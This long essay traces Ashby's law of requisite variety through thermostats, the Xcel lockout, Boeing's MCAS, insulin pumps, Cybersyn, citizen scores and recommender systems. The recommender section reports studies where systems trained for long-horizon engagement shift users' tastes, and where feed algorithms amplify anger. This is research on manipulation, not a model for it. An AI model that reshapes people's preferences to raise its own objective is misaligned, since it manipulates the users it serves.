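The heater reduces eight kinds of weather to two room temperatures. No choice of replies could reduce them to one. Each temperature appears at most once in any column, so it appears at most four times in the whole table, and four cells cannot cover eight rows. The same reasoning gives the general law:

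outcome variety ≥ disturbance variety / regulator variety

Variety is often easier to handle as a logarithm to base 2, which gives a number of bits. Eight disturbances are 3 bits, four responses are 2 bits and two outcomes are 1 bit. Division then becomes subtraction:

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(regulator)

In this example, 3 − 2 = 1. With eight settings, the heater would also have 3 bits and could hold the room at 20 °C in all eight kinds of weather. With only one setting, each kind of weather would produce a different temperature.

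H can also stand for entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, which accounts for how often each state occurs. Ashby's entropy version adds a term to the right-hand side for the uncertainty that remains about the regulator's response once the disturbance is known. This term is zero for a heater that always uses the same setting in the same weather. If the heater picks its settings at random, the term cancels the whole benefit of having several settings.

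The law sets a minimum number of outcomes, but does not guarantee that a regulator reaches it. The law also applies regardless of whether the outcomes are good. A heater whose settings added 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees could also limit the room to two temperatures, but they would be 20 °C and 16 °C.

### What the law assumes

The result depends on the rule that no outcome appears twice in a column, which means that if the regulator does nothing, every difference in the disturbance changes the outcome. Many real systems don't behave like this. Thick walls might make a cooling of 0 degrees indistinguishable from a cooling of 1, and a cooling of 2 from a cooling of 3. The walls would then remove 1 bit before the heater did anything, and four settings would be enough to keep the temperature constant. Ashby allowed for this by subtracting another term from the minimum.

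People often quote a stronger version of the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects this version because it leaves out buffering. A bacterium can only move at random more often or less often, yet this is enough for it to find food and avoid many kinds of poison.

In *The Status of Requisite Variety*, Dewhurst (1991) calls Ashby's law of requisite variety "a limited tautology" that may cause engineers to miss good designs if they treat it as a fact about the world. Ashby himself wrote that the law owed nothing to experiment, because it describes how entries can be arranged in a table. The law therefore holds for the table, but anyone who applies it to a house or a country has to show that the table fits the real system.

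### When a person's action is the disturbance

Ashby observed that a person in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn cannot tell whether it is hot outside. If she can tell, the air conditioner is failing. A good regulator keeps information about a disturbance, such as the heat outside, from reaching the thing it regulates.

The same holds if the disturbance in the table comes from the people in the room instead of the weather. They can open up to seven windows, each of which cools the room by one degree, so they have eight possible actions, or 3 bits. With a four-setting heater, the room is at 20 °C when an even number of windows is open and 19 °C when an odd number is, which leaves the people 1 bit of influence over its temperature. Replacing it with an eight-setting heater removes that influence, because the room then stays at 20 °C whatever they do.

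This is the mathematical basis for the fear that control systems take choices away. But Ashby also showed how the same heater can increase a person's power. He added a controller, who tells the regulator which outcome to aim for. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the outcome, whatever the disturbances. A person who sets a good thermostat can have any temperature on its dial in any weather, which she could not with an open fire.

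A tenant's influence over a thermostat depends on whether she sets the target temperature or only disturbs the room's temperature. Suppose the thermostat has eight settings, from 18 °C to 25 °C, which give her 3 bits of choice. If the landlord caps the dial so that only four settings work, she has 2 bits. If he locks it at one temperature, she has 0 bits. The thermostat regulates the room equally well in all three cases, but when the dial is locked, the landlord makes the choice that the tenant used to make.

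Bits are a crude measure of choice. A cap that leaves 18 °C to 21 °C and a cap that leaves 22 °C to 25 °C both leave 2 bits, but a tenant in a heatwave would much prefer the first. The count also covers only one variable, and holding one variable steady can make other things possible. Ashby pointed out that a driver on a winding lane gets from one town to another by continually turning the wheel to stay at an almost constant distance from the verge. Similarly, a constant room temperature lets a tenant sleep through the night without getting up to feed a stove.

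A weak regulator can also restrict people. If a system must keep its outcomes within narrow limits and cannot add responses, it can satisfy the inequality only by buffering or by reducing the variety of the disturbances. For example, an office that can process only four kinds of request may print a form with four boxes. People with a fifth kind of request lose an option because the office lacks the capacity to handle it.

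### The locked thermostats in Colorado

On a Tuesday at the end of August 2022, the electricity company Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of about 22,000 households in Colorado. They belonged to AC Rewards, a programme that paid customers $100 for joining and $25 a year to let the company adjust their air conditioning when demand was high. KNSI's *22000 colorado xcel energy customers lose control of thermostat* (2022) puts total enrolment at roughly 45,600, so the lock affected about half of the members.

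Emmett Romine, a vice president at Xcel, told reporters that an unexpected outage in Pueblo had coincided with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioners. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* also quotes Tony Talarico, who tried to turn up the cooling in his partner's home while it was over 90 °F (32 °C) outside. The thermostat showed a message about an energy emergency and stayed at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C). Some customers wrote on social media that their homes had reached 88 °F (31 °C).

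An electricity company has to keep supply equal to demand at every moment, and a household that turns up its air conditioning disturbs that balance. The company would usually respond by generating more power, but the outage had reduced its capacity to do so, so it reduced the disturbances instead. Talarico's choice of thermostat setting fell to 0 bits for several hours, although he could still open a window or leave the house.

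People at the company had designed a rule for emergencies, and it applied to members because they were members. It relied on no correlation about Talarico, since neither Romine's explanation nor the customers' accounts involve a prediction about individual households. The critics' first premise, that the system learns correlations, was not needed for people to lose control of a device in their own homes.

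It is less clear how far customers had agreed to the lockout. Romine stressed that the programme was voluntary. Talarico said he had no idea that the company could lock him out, and he had little reason to suspect it, because in the programme's six years customers had always been able to override the company's adjustments. Day to day, they could choose from as wide a range of settings as anyone else until the company used a power it had held all along.

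### Speed assistance and the driver's override

A milder example is intelligent speed assistance, which Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 has required in all new cars sold in the European Union since July 2024. The car gets the speed limit from a camera that reads road signs, an electronic map, or both. If the driver exceeds the limit, the car warns her with a sound or vibration, pushes back against her foot through the accelerator pedal, or gently slows down. Manufacturers can choose among these methods.

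Under the regulation, the system must not affect the driver's ability to exceed the speed it prompts. If the car slows itself, she can override the system by pressing the accelerator harder. She can also switch it off, although it comes back on the next time she starts the car. Measured in bits, she has lost no choice, because every speed that was available before is still available, though the system changes how much effort some of them take.

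The control here comes mostly from a rule that legislators and road authorities designed. However, the car uses the camera's reading as a proxy for the legal limit, and image-recognition software typically learns from correlations between patterns of pixels and types of sign. A camera may pick up a 50 km/h sign on a slip road while the car is on a motorway with a limit of 120 km/h. If the driver can override the system, this error is an annoyance. If the car enforced the reading strictly, it would slow to 50 km/h in fast traffic because it would be treating a mistaken correlation as a rule with no exceptions.

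### MCAS and the single sensor

Such an error can be much worse when the override is hard to use, as it was in the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was active when a pilot flew by hand with the wing flaps up. If a sensor indicated that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

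The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report (2019), MCAS kept pushing the nose down, and the captain brought it back up more than twenty times with a switch on the control column. Each time, MCAS could start again five seconds after he released the switch. He then handed over to the first officer, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false reading from a single sensor, killing 157 people.

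In Ashby's terms, the pilots were trying to set the target while the system treated their corrections as disturbances. MCAS followed a designed rule rather than one learned from data, and that rule used one sensor's reading as a proxy for the wing's true angle to the oncoming air.

The pilots could stop MCAS with two cockpit switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, used these switches and landed safely. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, so the crew of flight 610 had to work out what was happening while alarms sounded and the nose kept dropping. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but at high speed they could not move the stabiliser enough with the hand wheel. Flight data suggest that they turned the motor back on, after which MCAS acted again. An option in the design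 may be of little use to people who have only a few minutes and too little information.

Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and does nothing if their readings disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and it can never push the nose down further than pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. It still follows a designed rule, but the rule now relies on a better measurement and pilots can override it.

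### A control system that widens choice

Automated insulin delivery has the same basic parts as these systems but affects the person inside rather differently. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. High blood sugar damages organs over the years, and low blood sugar can cause unconsciousness within hours. Without automation, a patient has to measure her blood sugar and calculate insulin doses many times a day. An automated system reads a sensor under her skin every few minutes, predicts how her blood sugar will change and adjusts the flow from an insulin pump.

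Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested one such system in a six-month randomised trial with 168 patients. Patients who used it spent 71% of the time in the recommended blood sugar range, up from 61% before the trial. The control group, which had a sensor and an ordinary pump, stayed at 59%.

The system uses all three kinds of mechanism. The sensor measures sugar in the fluid between cells, which is a proxy for sugar in the blood and lags a few minutes behind it. The prediction uses regularities in how blood sugar changes, and a designed rule turns the prediction into a dose. Patients still announce their meals to the system and can tell it when they are about to exercise.

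A late dinner or a long walk disturbs this system in the same way that an open window disturbs a thermostat. If the system works well, her blood sugar depends less on when she eats or whether she walks, so she is freer to do either. The trial measured blood sugar and not freedom, which makes her greater freedom an inference, but it seems a safe one for anyone who no longer has to wake up at night to check a reading.

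A control system reduces people's choices when it makes an outcome they want to influence independent of their actions, and they can neither change the target nor get the outcome another way. The same mathematics applies to the patient and to the household with the locked thermostat, since in both cases a regulator makes an outcome depend less on what a person does. The patient wants her blood sugar to stay constant while she varies her dinners and walks, and the regulator lets her do that. Talarico wanted to change the temperature that Xcel was holding fixed, and Xcel had picked the target for its own purposes.

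### Machines for governing

Ashby thought that his law applied to politics as well. He wrote that Hitler's power of regulation over Germany, commonly said to be total, was by the law "just 1 man-power, and no more". One person can take in and send out only so much information in a day. Ashby admitted that this claim would have to be tested in the future, but it is hard to see how anyone could test it, since a dictator also has officials, police and informers who add to his capacity. The remark does explain why computers alarmed some early readers of cybernetics. If control over a population is limited by the capacity to process information, computers could increase that control.

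Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948. The book was by Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who had named the field. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner* (governing machine) that would collect data about people, calculate their most probable reactions and tell the state how to act. The state would then be the best-informed player in every game its citizens played. He thought such a machine might reduce some of the world's chaos, but he also feared a tyranny that would make the all-powerful state of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* look harmless.

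Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that the machine was too weak to rule on its own, because it could not take account of the enormous range of things people might do. He thought it could dominate only a society in which individuals hardly differed from one another. He feared that some people would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else, or would govern by methods as indifferent to human possibilities as a machine's. Both men were making predictions rather than describing an existing system.

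Wiener's answer, like Ashby's analysis of the controller, shifts attention from the machine to whoever sets its target. *Human Control and Autonomy in Cybernetic Systems* (2014), a review of historical work, similarly argues that cybernetics neither supports nor contradicts freedom as such, and that each system reflects the beliefs of the organisation it serves. One of its examples is the T-6, an anti-aircraft gun director that the Sperry company built for the US Army before Wiener published his books. Nine soldiers operated it, one for each variable in the calculation, and engineers called them "manual servomechanisms", meaning human substitutes for motors. The soldiers were literally inside a control system, and their task left them almost no room for choice. But an army is not a typical employer, and it would have wanted obedience from gunners with or without a computer.

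### Beer's claim that feedback can enlarge liberty

The British management consultant Stafford Beer drew the opposite political lesson from Ashby's law. He reasoned that if a central authority cannot have enough variety to regulate a whole economy, it should leave most decisions to the people closest to them. In 1971 Salvador Allende's government in Chile invited him to help manage the industries it was nationalising, which led to a project called Cybersyn.

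Factories sent production figures to the capital, Santiago, over a network of telex machines, which transmitted typed messages. A statistical program compared the figures with expected values and flagged unusual ones. Under Beer's design, a warning went first to the factory's own managers and reached higher officials only if the problem persisted. This limit was meant to protect the factory's autonomy.

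The historian Eden Medina reconstructed the project in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011). The project's best-documented success came in October 1972, when a strike by truck owners threatened supplies. Officials used the telex network to learn where goods were running short and to direct the trucks that were still running. This is good evidence that fast communication helped a government cope with an emergency, but it doesn't show that anyone became freer. Medina also found that workers played a much smaller part in designing the system than Beer had hoped, and that engineers dealt mainly with managers. A military coup ended the project in September 1973.

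In the same year Beer gave the radio lectures published as *Designing Freedom*. He argued that institutions usually cope with complexity by reducing the variety of the people they serve, much as the office with the four-box form does. He claimed that with computers and quick feedback, institutions could instead increase their own variety and give people more freedom. Ashby's inequality allows this, since a regulator with more responses can accept more disturbances for the same range of outcomes. It does not imply that an institution with more capacity will use it to give people more freedom, and Cybersyn did not last long enough to provide a test.

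### Nudging and citizen scores

By 2015, companies held far more data about individuals than Dubarle could have expected. That year, the physicist and social scientist Dirk Helbing, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and seven co-authors warned in a *Digital Manifesto* that society was moving from programming computers to programming people. They were particularly worried about nudging, which means steering people by how their options are presented, without forbidding any of them. With detailed personal data, they argued, governments and companies could tailor nudges to each person and steer whole populations while bypassing democratic debate.

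As evidence, the manifesto cited personalised recommendations and China's plans for a "citizen score" that would affect access to loans, jobs and travel. It predicted that such tools would merge into automated control of society, and proposed countermeasures such as giving people control over their own data.

The Chinese plans were more varied than the phrase "citizen score" suggests. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) summarises research by the legal scholar Rogier Creemers on what China had built by 2018. Under the national system, authorities blacklisted people for acts such as tax evasion but did not give citizens a score. Blacklisted people could lose access to high-speed trains, luxury hotels or fee-paying schools. Apart from credit scoring, Creemers found little evidence that algorithms analysed people's behaviour.

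Some local experiments did use scores. Suining county gave each citizen 1,000 points and deducted 50 for a drunk-driving conviction and 35 for having a child without permission. It sorted people into classes from A to D, gave class A better access to jobs, and scrutinised the lower classes more closely. The county dropped the classes after state media criticised them. A blacklist that keeps someone off a train removes a choice, and so did Suining's classes. But officials had designed these rules to punish people for what they had done, listing the offences and setting the points for each. The manifesto was right that the state would attach broad penalties to personal records, but its picture of a single automated score for every citizen did not match the national system that Creemers described.

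### Social machines

The computer scientists Cristianini and Scantamburlo define a social machine as a system in which people and technical parts interact to perform a task that no single part could easily perform. Assembly lines, auctions and Wikipedia are examples. A social machine is autonomous when it pursues a goal of its own and none of its participants controls its overall behaviour. Amazon's recommendations work this way, because customers who are just shopping provide the data the company uses to increase sales.

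Such a machine can control the people in it if it also scores them and attaches rewards or penalties to the scores. The score replaces the sensor, and the rewards and penalties replace the boiler switch. The technology investor Tim O'Reilly recommended this arrangement in 2013 under the name "algorithmic regulation". He gave as his example the ride-hailing company Uber, where passengers rate their drivers and the company removes the worst-rated ones without any government inspector.

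Cristianini and Scantamburlo quote a 2018 article by Alex Rosenblat, who reported that in some of its services Uber could deactivate drivers whose average rating fell below 4.6 stars out of 5. Some drivers put up with bad behaviour from passengers because they were afraid of a poor rating. A driver can still ask an abusive passenger to get out, but the rating system makes that choice riskier. This effect also differs from what O'Reilly had praised, since the stars were supposed to measure good service and here they rewarded drivers for not objecting to bad behaviour.

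Stars are a proxy, and people adapt to a proxy in ways its designers did not intend. University rankings had the same problem. Newspapers and magazines published them to inform the public, and universities responded by hiring "ranking managers" and changing internal rules to improve their position. Ashby's reasoning helps to explain why this is common. A controller that receives only a score cannot respond differently to two kinds of behaviour that produce the same score, so people can choose whichever they prefer. People therefore have more freedom than the image of a perfectly controlled society suggests, although they have to use it to manage their scores.

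Evidence about Uber and the rankings supports the claim that scores change behaviour in particular organisations, but it does not show that a whole society could be run this way. Cristianini and Scantamburlo describe algorithmic regulation of society as little more than a tempting idea. By their definition, the Chinese system was not an autonomous social machine, because it used lists and did not generate its penalties automatically. Their warnings about society are conditional. If friends' scores counted towards one's own, for instance, people might avoid anyone with a low score, and those with low scores would have fewer opportunities to improve them. This would be a self-fulfilling prediction like the one that affected the bank's borrowers, but Cristianini and Scantamburlo cite no case in which it happened.

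They also predict a "gravitational pull", in which a voluntary system becomes unavoidable because everyone else has joined. Leaving is easy when a system is small and has alternatives. A member of AC Rewards who left the programme lost $25 a year but kept her electricity supply. A driver who leaves Uber may have to find other work, and a business that stays off the internet loses many of its customers. All three have the same formal right to leave, so counting the options that a system's rules allow misses most of the difference between these cases.

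## Do recommender systems narrow what people choose?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders what a person sees, usually based on past behaviour. Netflix uses one to fill its home page. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 80% of the 97 billion hours watched on Netflix in the first half of 2026 to these recommendations.

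A recommender system leaves subscribers free to search for any title in the catalogue, but it affects which titles they notice and how much effort it takes to find the others. Critics fear that this is enough to narrow what people read, watch and think. In 2011 the American writer Eli Pariser gave this fear its best-known name, the "filter bubble".

### What narrowing can mean

People who say that recommender systems narrow choice may be talking about how varied one person's choices are, how similar different people's choices are, or how people's preferences change. These can move in opposite directions.

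A recommender can narrow what each person watches while making people's viewing less alike, or broaden what each person watches while making their viewing more alike. Suppose two subscribers each watch two thrillers and two comedies a week. The recommender detects that one slightly prefers thrillers and the other comedies, and soon one watches four thrillers and the other four comedies. Now suppose the service shows everyone the same list of hits. A thriller fan and a comedy fan, who used to watch mostly their favorite genre, both end up watching the same two thrillers and two comedies.

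Neither example shows whether anyone's taste has changed. The comedy fan may have watched two thrillers only because they were at the top of the page.

Field experiments often report a related measure, how evenly all users' combined choices are spread across the catalogue. If people choose as many items as before, a more even spread usually means that two people picked at random have fewer choices in common.

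### Retraining on choices the system shaped

Companies regularly retrain their recommenders on what people clicked, watched or bought. Those records partly reflect earlier recommendations, just as the bank's default records partly reflected its own interest rates.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, studied this loop in a simulation. They created 100 artificial users with fixed tastes and added ten new items at every step. Each user then picked one item based on how much she expected to like it and how high it ranked. She would pick the tenth-ranked item over the first only if it looked about six times as attractive.

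The team compared four common types of recommender, based respectively on overall popularity, item attributes, the choices of a user's friends, and patterns across all users' histories (matrix factorisation). For comparison, it added a recommender that ranked items at random and an ideal one that was given every user's true tastes.

To measure similarity, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one most like her according to the system. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If two users have picked ten items each and share five, the result is 5/15, or one third. Some overlap is desirable, because people with similar tastes enjoy the same things, so the team measured how far the overlap exceeded what the ideal recommender produced.

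When the team trained the systems only once, users became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When it retrained them at every step, all four types of system made users more alike than was ideal, by a growing margin, and users did not enjoy their items any more than before. Users who got the least enjoyment tended to have the most in common with their nearest neighbour. This may be because a person with unusual tastes gets suggestions meant for the majority and picks the best of them, and the system then treats her choice as evidence that she belongs to the majority.

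*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulated a user whose tastes could change. The system showed her five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. For some items, each click made her a little more interested, and each failure to click made her a little less interested. If she was more likely than not to click on such an item, her interest tended to grow every time she saw it, which made the next click more likely. For other items, each click made her a little less interested.

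Jiang and colleagues compared five algorithms. Under four of them, both the items on display and the user's strongest interests quickly shrank to the five items that clicking reinforced most. Under the fifth, which chose items at random, the user's interests drifted much more slowly. The best remedies were to keep recommending some items at random and to add new ones at a steady rate. But a small amount of randomness could make things worse, because it helped the system discover the items whose appeal grew fastest.

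*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which people's tastes move towards whatever they see. In this model, algorithms that experiment less can push users' tastes towards extremes.

These results depend heavily on what the researchers assumed about people. Jiang and colleagues assumed that clicking on something can make a person like it more, without limit, whereas real people also get bored. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports another simulation, based on data from the music service Last.fm and from Amazon. The more the simulated users relied on recommendations, the more varied each user's choices became. The increase was sharp in the music data but mild and uneven in the Amazon data. Simulations therefore show that retraining can narrow choice, but their results differ on whether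 it usually does.

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

A field experiment shows the same loop working in an unexpected direction. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform's campaign to reduce late-night use. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform gave a higher ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. to videos in which celebrities told people to go to bed. It compared this group with the rest of its users.

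The campaign increased the group's late-night use by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the platform stopped promoting the videos.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the recommender's data. The recommender had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users who would have liked them, so it had few clicks to indicate their interest, much as a lender never finds out whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. The campaign supplied the missing clicks, and the recommender then continued to show related videos.

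Random assignment shows that the campaign caused the extra use. The explanation is less certain, because people who had stayed up late for a week might have kept doing so out of habit. To support their account, Luo and colleagues use the platform's logs to trace how the mix of videos in people's feeds changed. If they are right, the old feed was narrower than these users' tastes, and widening it gave them more videos they enjoyed but also led them to sleep less.

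### How much does position matter?

Ranking can steer people even if nobody ever retrains the system, because people pay more attention to what comes first. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, give a formula for performative power, the extent to which a firm can steer people. Let *z*(*u*) describe what a user *u* does now, and *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*) what she would do if the firm took some action *f*, such as changing its ranking. The firm's performative power is

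*P* = the largest value, over all actions *f* open to the firm, of the average of dist(*z*(*u*), *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*)) across users

Here dist measures how different the two behaviours are, for example as the difference in minutes spent watching a certain type of video. An investigator who knows the effect of just one action available to the firm knows that *P* is at least that large, because the firm's most powerful action must have at least that effect.

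Hardt and colleagues apply this to search advertising, using Narayanan and Kalyanam's (2015) estimate of how much an advertisement gains from being in the top slot. Search engines rank advertisements by a score, so an advertisement that only just won the top slot should otherwise resemble one that only just missed it. In this comparison, moving from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display to the second slot's average of 0.02326, an increase of about 21%.

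The firm could do much more than swap two advertisements, so its real power is probably greater. However, the calculation assumes that what one person sees does not affect what another clicks, which would be a poor assumption for a social network. The increase is also large only in relative terms, amounting to one extra click in about 208 displays. Nearly everyone ignored the advertisement in either slot.

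Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can gain almost nothing more by steering people than it gains by predicting them well. In their model of a market, a firm has more power if it can treat each user differently and less if users have good alternatives. When two firms offer interchangeable services, each firm's power can fall to zero.

Power in this sense need not be harmful. A search engine that puts the most useful page first strongly affects what people click, and most of them are glad of it.

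### Making people easier to please

A system that picks each item for its chance of an immediate click gains nothing by planning ahead. If engineers instead train it to maximise engagement over weeks or months, it can score higher by first changing what people like. Suppose a video service has thousands of football clips and only a few about pottery. A pottery enthusiast will soon run out of things to watch, but if the service can get her interested in football, she may watch for years. The engineers do not have to intend this, because training rewards any sequence of recommendations that increases viewing.

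*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea in a simulation. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130 degrees. Users whose tastes lay in certain other parts of the circle chose less randomly, so a system could get more engagement by shifting tastes there. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over the whole period. Both shifted users' tastes, but the second shifted them much further and concentrated them in one small region.

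Engagement scores alone would not reveal a problem, because by then users did like what they were getting. Carroll and colleagues therefore also scored each system's recommendations against the tastes users had started with, and against the tastes users would have developed if they had received random recommendations. They call changes of taste they are prepared to trust "safe shifts", and they treat a large departure from these as a warning sign. They then trained a third system to do well on all three scores.

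| Tastes used to score the recommendations | Immediate engagement | Long-horizon engagement | Long-horizon, trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system had the highest engagement, but its recommendations had no value by users' initial standards. The third system had somewhat lower engagement but did far better on the other two scores.

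A real company cannot directly observe the tastes it would need to know to calculate these scores, so Carroll and colleagues propose estimating the scores with a model trained on records of what people saw and chose. The model infers a person's current tastes from her history and predicts her next choice. It then adds that simulated choice to her history and repeats the process, which shows how her tastes might develop under a recommender that nobody has yet used.

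In the simulation, the model's estimates ranked the systems correctly but overrated the unsafe one. A long-horizon system trained on simulated choices without the safeguards had a true total of 3.36 across the three scores, but the model estimated 7.17. A company that set a minimum acceptable score might therefore approve a system it should reject.

Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that changing people's tastes would help the recommender system meet its objective, and they say this won't be true of every real setting. The simulation shows that the incentive can exist and that a system can act on it. It is not evidence that any existing service has changed its users' tastes this way.

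Carroll and colleagues' standard for a harmless change is also open to dispute. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that people welcome some of the changes a recommender causes. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. If a cooking site gradually taught him to enjoy them, Carroll and colleagues' method might penalise the site for moving him away from his initial taste. Ashton and Franklin conclude that a system has to know a person's meta-preferences, meaning preferences about her own preferences.

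Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) add in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that how a taste changes also matters. Someone may be happy to acquire a taste by learning about a subject but object to acquiring it through a technique she was unaware of. They therefore distinguish change, permissible change and manipulation. Viewing records can show at most that a taste changed.

### Films, podcasts and shopping

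Netflix ran the largest recent experiment on what people consume. Between February and April 2025, the company kept a small fraction of its subscribers on an old version of its recommender while everyone else received improvements as engineers released them. Aridor and colleagues, all Netflix employees at the time, compared the two groups over 60 days, using data from 8,559,252 subscribers.

The improved recommender increased total viewing and the share of viewing that came from recommendations. It also moved viewing away from the most popular titles and towards moderately popular ones, but hardly affected the most obscure titles.

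Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the recommender suggests a hit whenever it is unsure what a person would like. As an invented example, suppose that among 100 subscribers, 60 would most enjoy a hit, 30 a moderately popular film and 10 an obscure one. The system correctly identifies the tastes of 15 of the 30 and one of the 10. It recommends the hit to the other 84 people, 24 of whom would have preferred something different. If the system improves and identifies 21 of the 30 and two of the 10, it recommends the hit to only 77 people. The moderately popular film gains six viewers and the obscure film gains one.

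This supports the case for recommenders, because people found films they would otherwise have missed. It also suggests that a crude recommender can concentrate choice more than a good one. But the experiment compared a good recommender with a slightly better one, so it does not show what people would watch without any recommendations. It also measured how viewing was spread across titles, not whether each subscriber's own viewing became more varied.

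*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates what would happen if Netflix used very different methods. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16% and hardly increase the diversity of viewing. Recommending whatever is popular would reduce engagement by 12% and matrix factorisation by 4%, and both would make viewing much less diverse. These predictions come from a statistical model, which the researchers checked against a randomised experiment. Popularity and matrix factorisation were also among the methods that made users too similar in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, so its results may apply better to older systems than to Netflix's current one.

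Two earlier field experiments measured variety both within each person's choices and across all users, and their results differed. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz et al., 2020) reports an experiment on about 900,000 users of the music service Spotify in 17 countries. Some received personalised podcast recommendations and others saw popular podcasts. Personalisation increased the number of podcasts people played by about 29%. It made each person's listening about 12% less diverse, but total listening across all users became about 6% more diverse because individuals specialised in different things.

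By contrast, in a randomised experiment with more than a million customers of a North American online retailer, Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found that "customers who bought this also bought" recommendations concentrated total sales on fewer products. Individual customers did not necessarily buy a narrower range, and in some cases they bought a wider one. The recommendations helped people discover products new to them, but similar people discovered the same products.

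Together, these experiments do not support a general claim that recommenders narrow choice. The effect depends on the method, the catalogue and what people would have seen instead. Spotify's users did each hear a smaller range of podcasts, which fits the description of a filter bubble in that one respect.

### Separating taste from ranking

A person who watches only one kind of political video may have found it through the recommender or gone looking for it. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by auditing platforms from outside.

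Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used bots to compare what people chose to watch on YouTube with what its recommender would have given them. Each bot first watched the same videos as a real person, so that YouTube would treat it like that person. One bot then kept copying the person's choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up watching videos that were less partisan than those the real people watched, and the gap was largest for people who watched the most partisan material.

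The same method showed how long a user's past viewing affects recommendations. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos. Recommendations on the home page changed more slowly.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They collected posts from the feeds of about 800 users in early 2023, compared the posts Twitter's algorithm had selected with those each user would have seen in chronological order, and asked the users what they thought of both. The algorithm selected more posts that expressed anger and more that were hostile to political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected. The algorithm had learned what people react to, which is only a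 proxy for what they want to see.

In the oldest well-known attempt to measure this, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), who worked for Facebook, studied 10.1 million of its American users who stated their politics on their profiles. Jiang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people's own choices matter more than the algorithm. This was true of conservatives, for whom ranking reduced exposure to opposing news by 5% and their own clicking reduced it by a further 17%. For liberals, the figures were 8% and 6%, so ranking mattered slightly more.

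Auditors also have trouble defining a person's own taste. Someone's present choices may reflect years of recommendations, and a bot that copies those choices will reproduce any such influence.

### Feeds and political attitudes

The most direct evidence on whether feeds change what people think comes from experiments that alter real users' feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X in 2023 to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. They measured the effects after seven weeks.

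People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several current issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Their party loyalty and their hostility towards the other side did not change significantly. Switching away from the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was turned off.

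Piccardi and colleagues (2025) also found an effect among X users, but on their feelings rather than their opinions. During the 2024 American election campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that moved posts expressing hostility to political opponents up or down in their feeds. After ten days, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder.

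Other experiments found no clear change in attitudes. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that resembled YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 participants either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. The slant influenced which videos people watched but had little detectable effect on their opinions.

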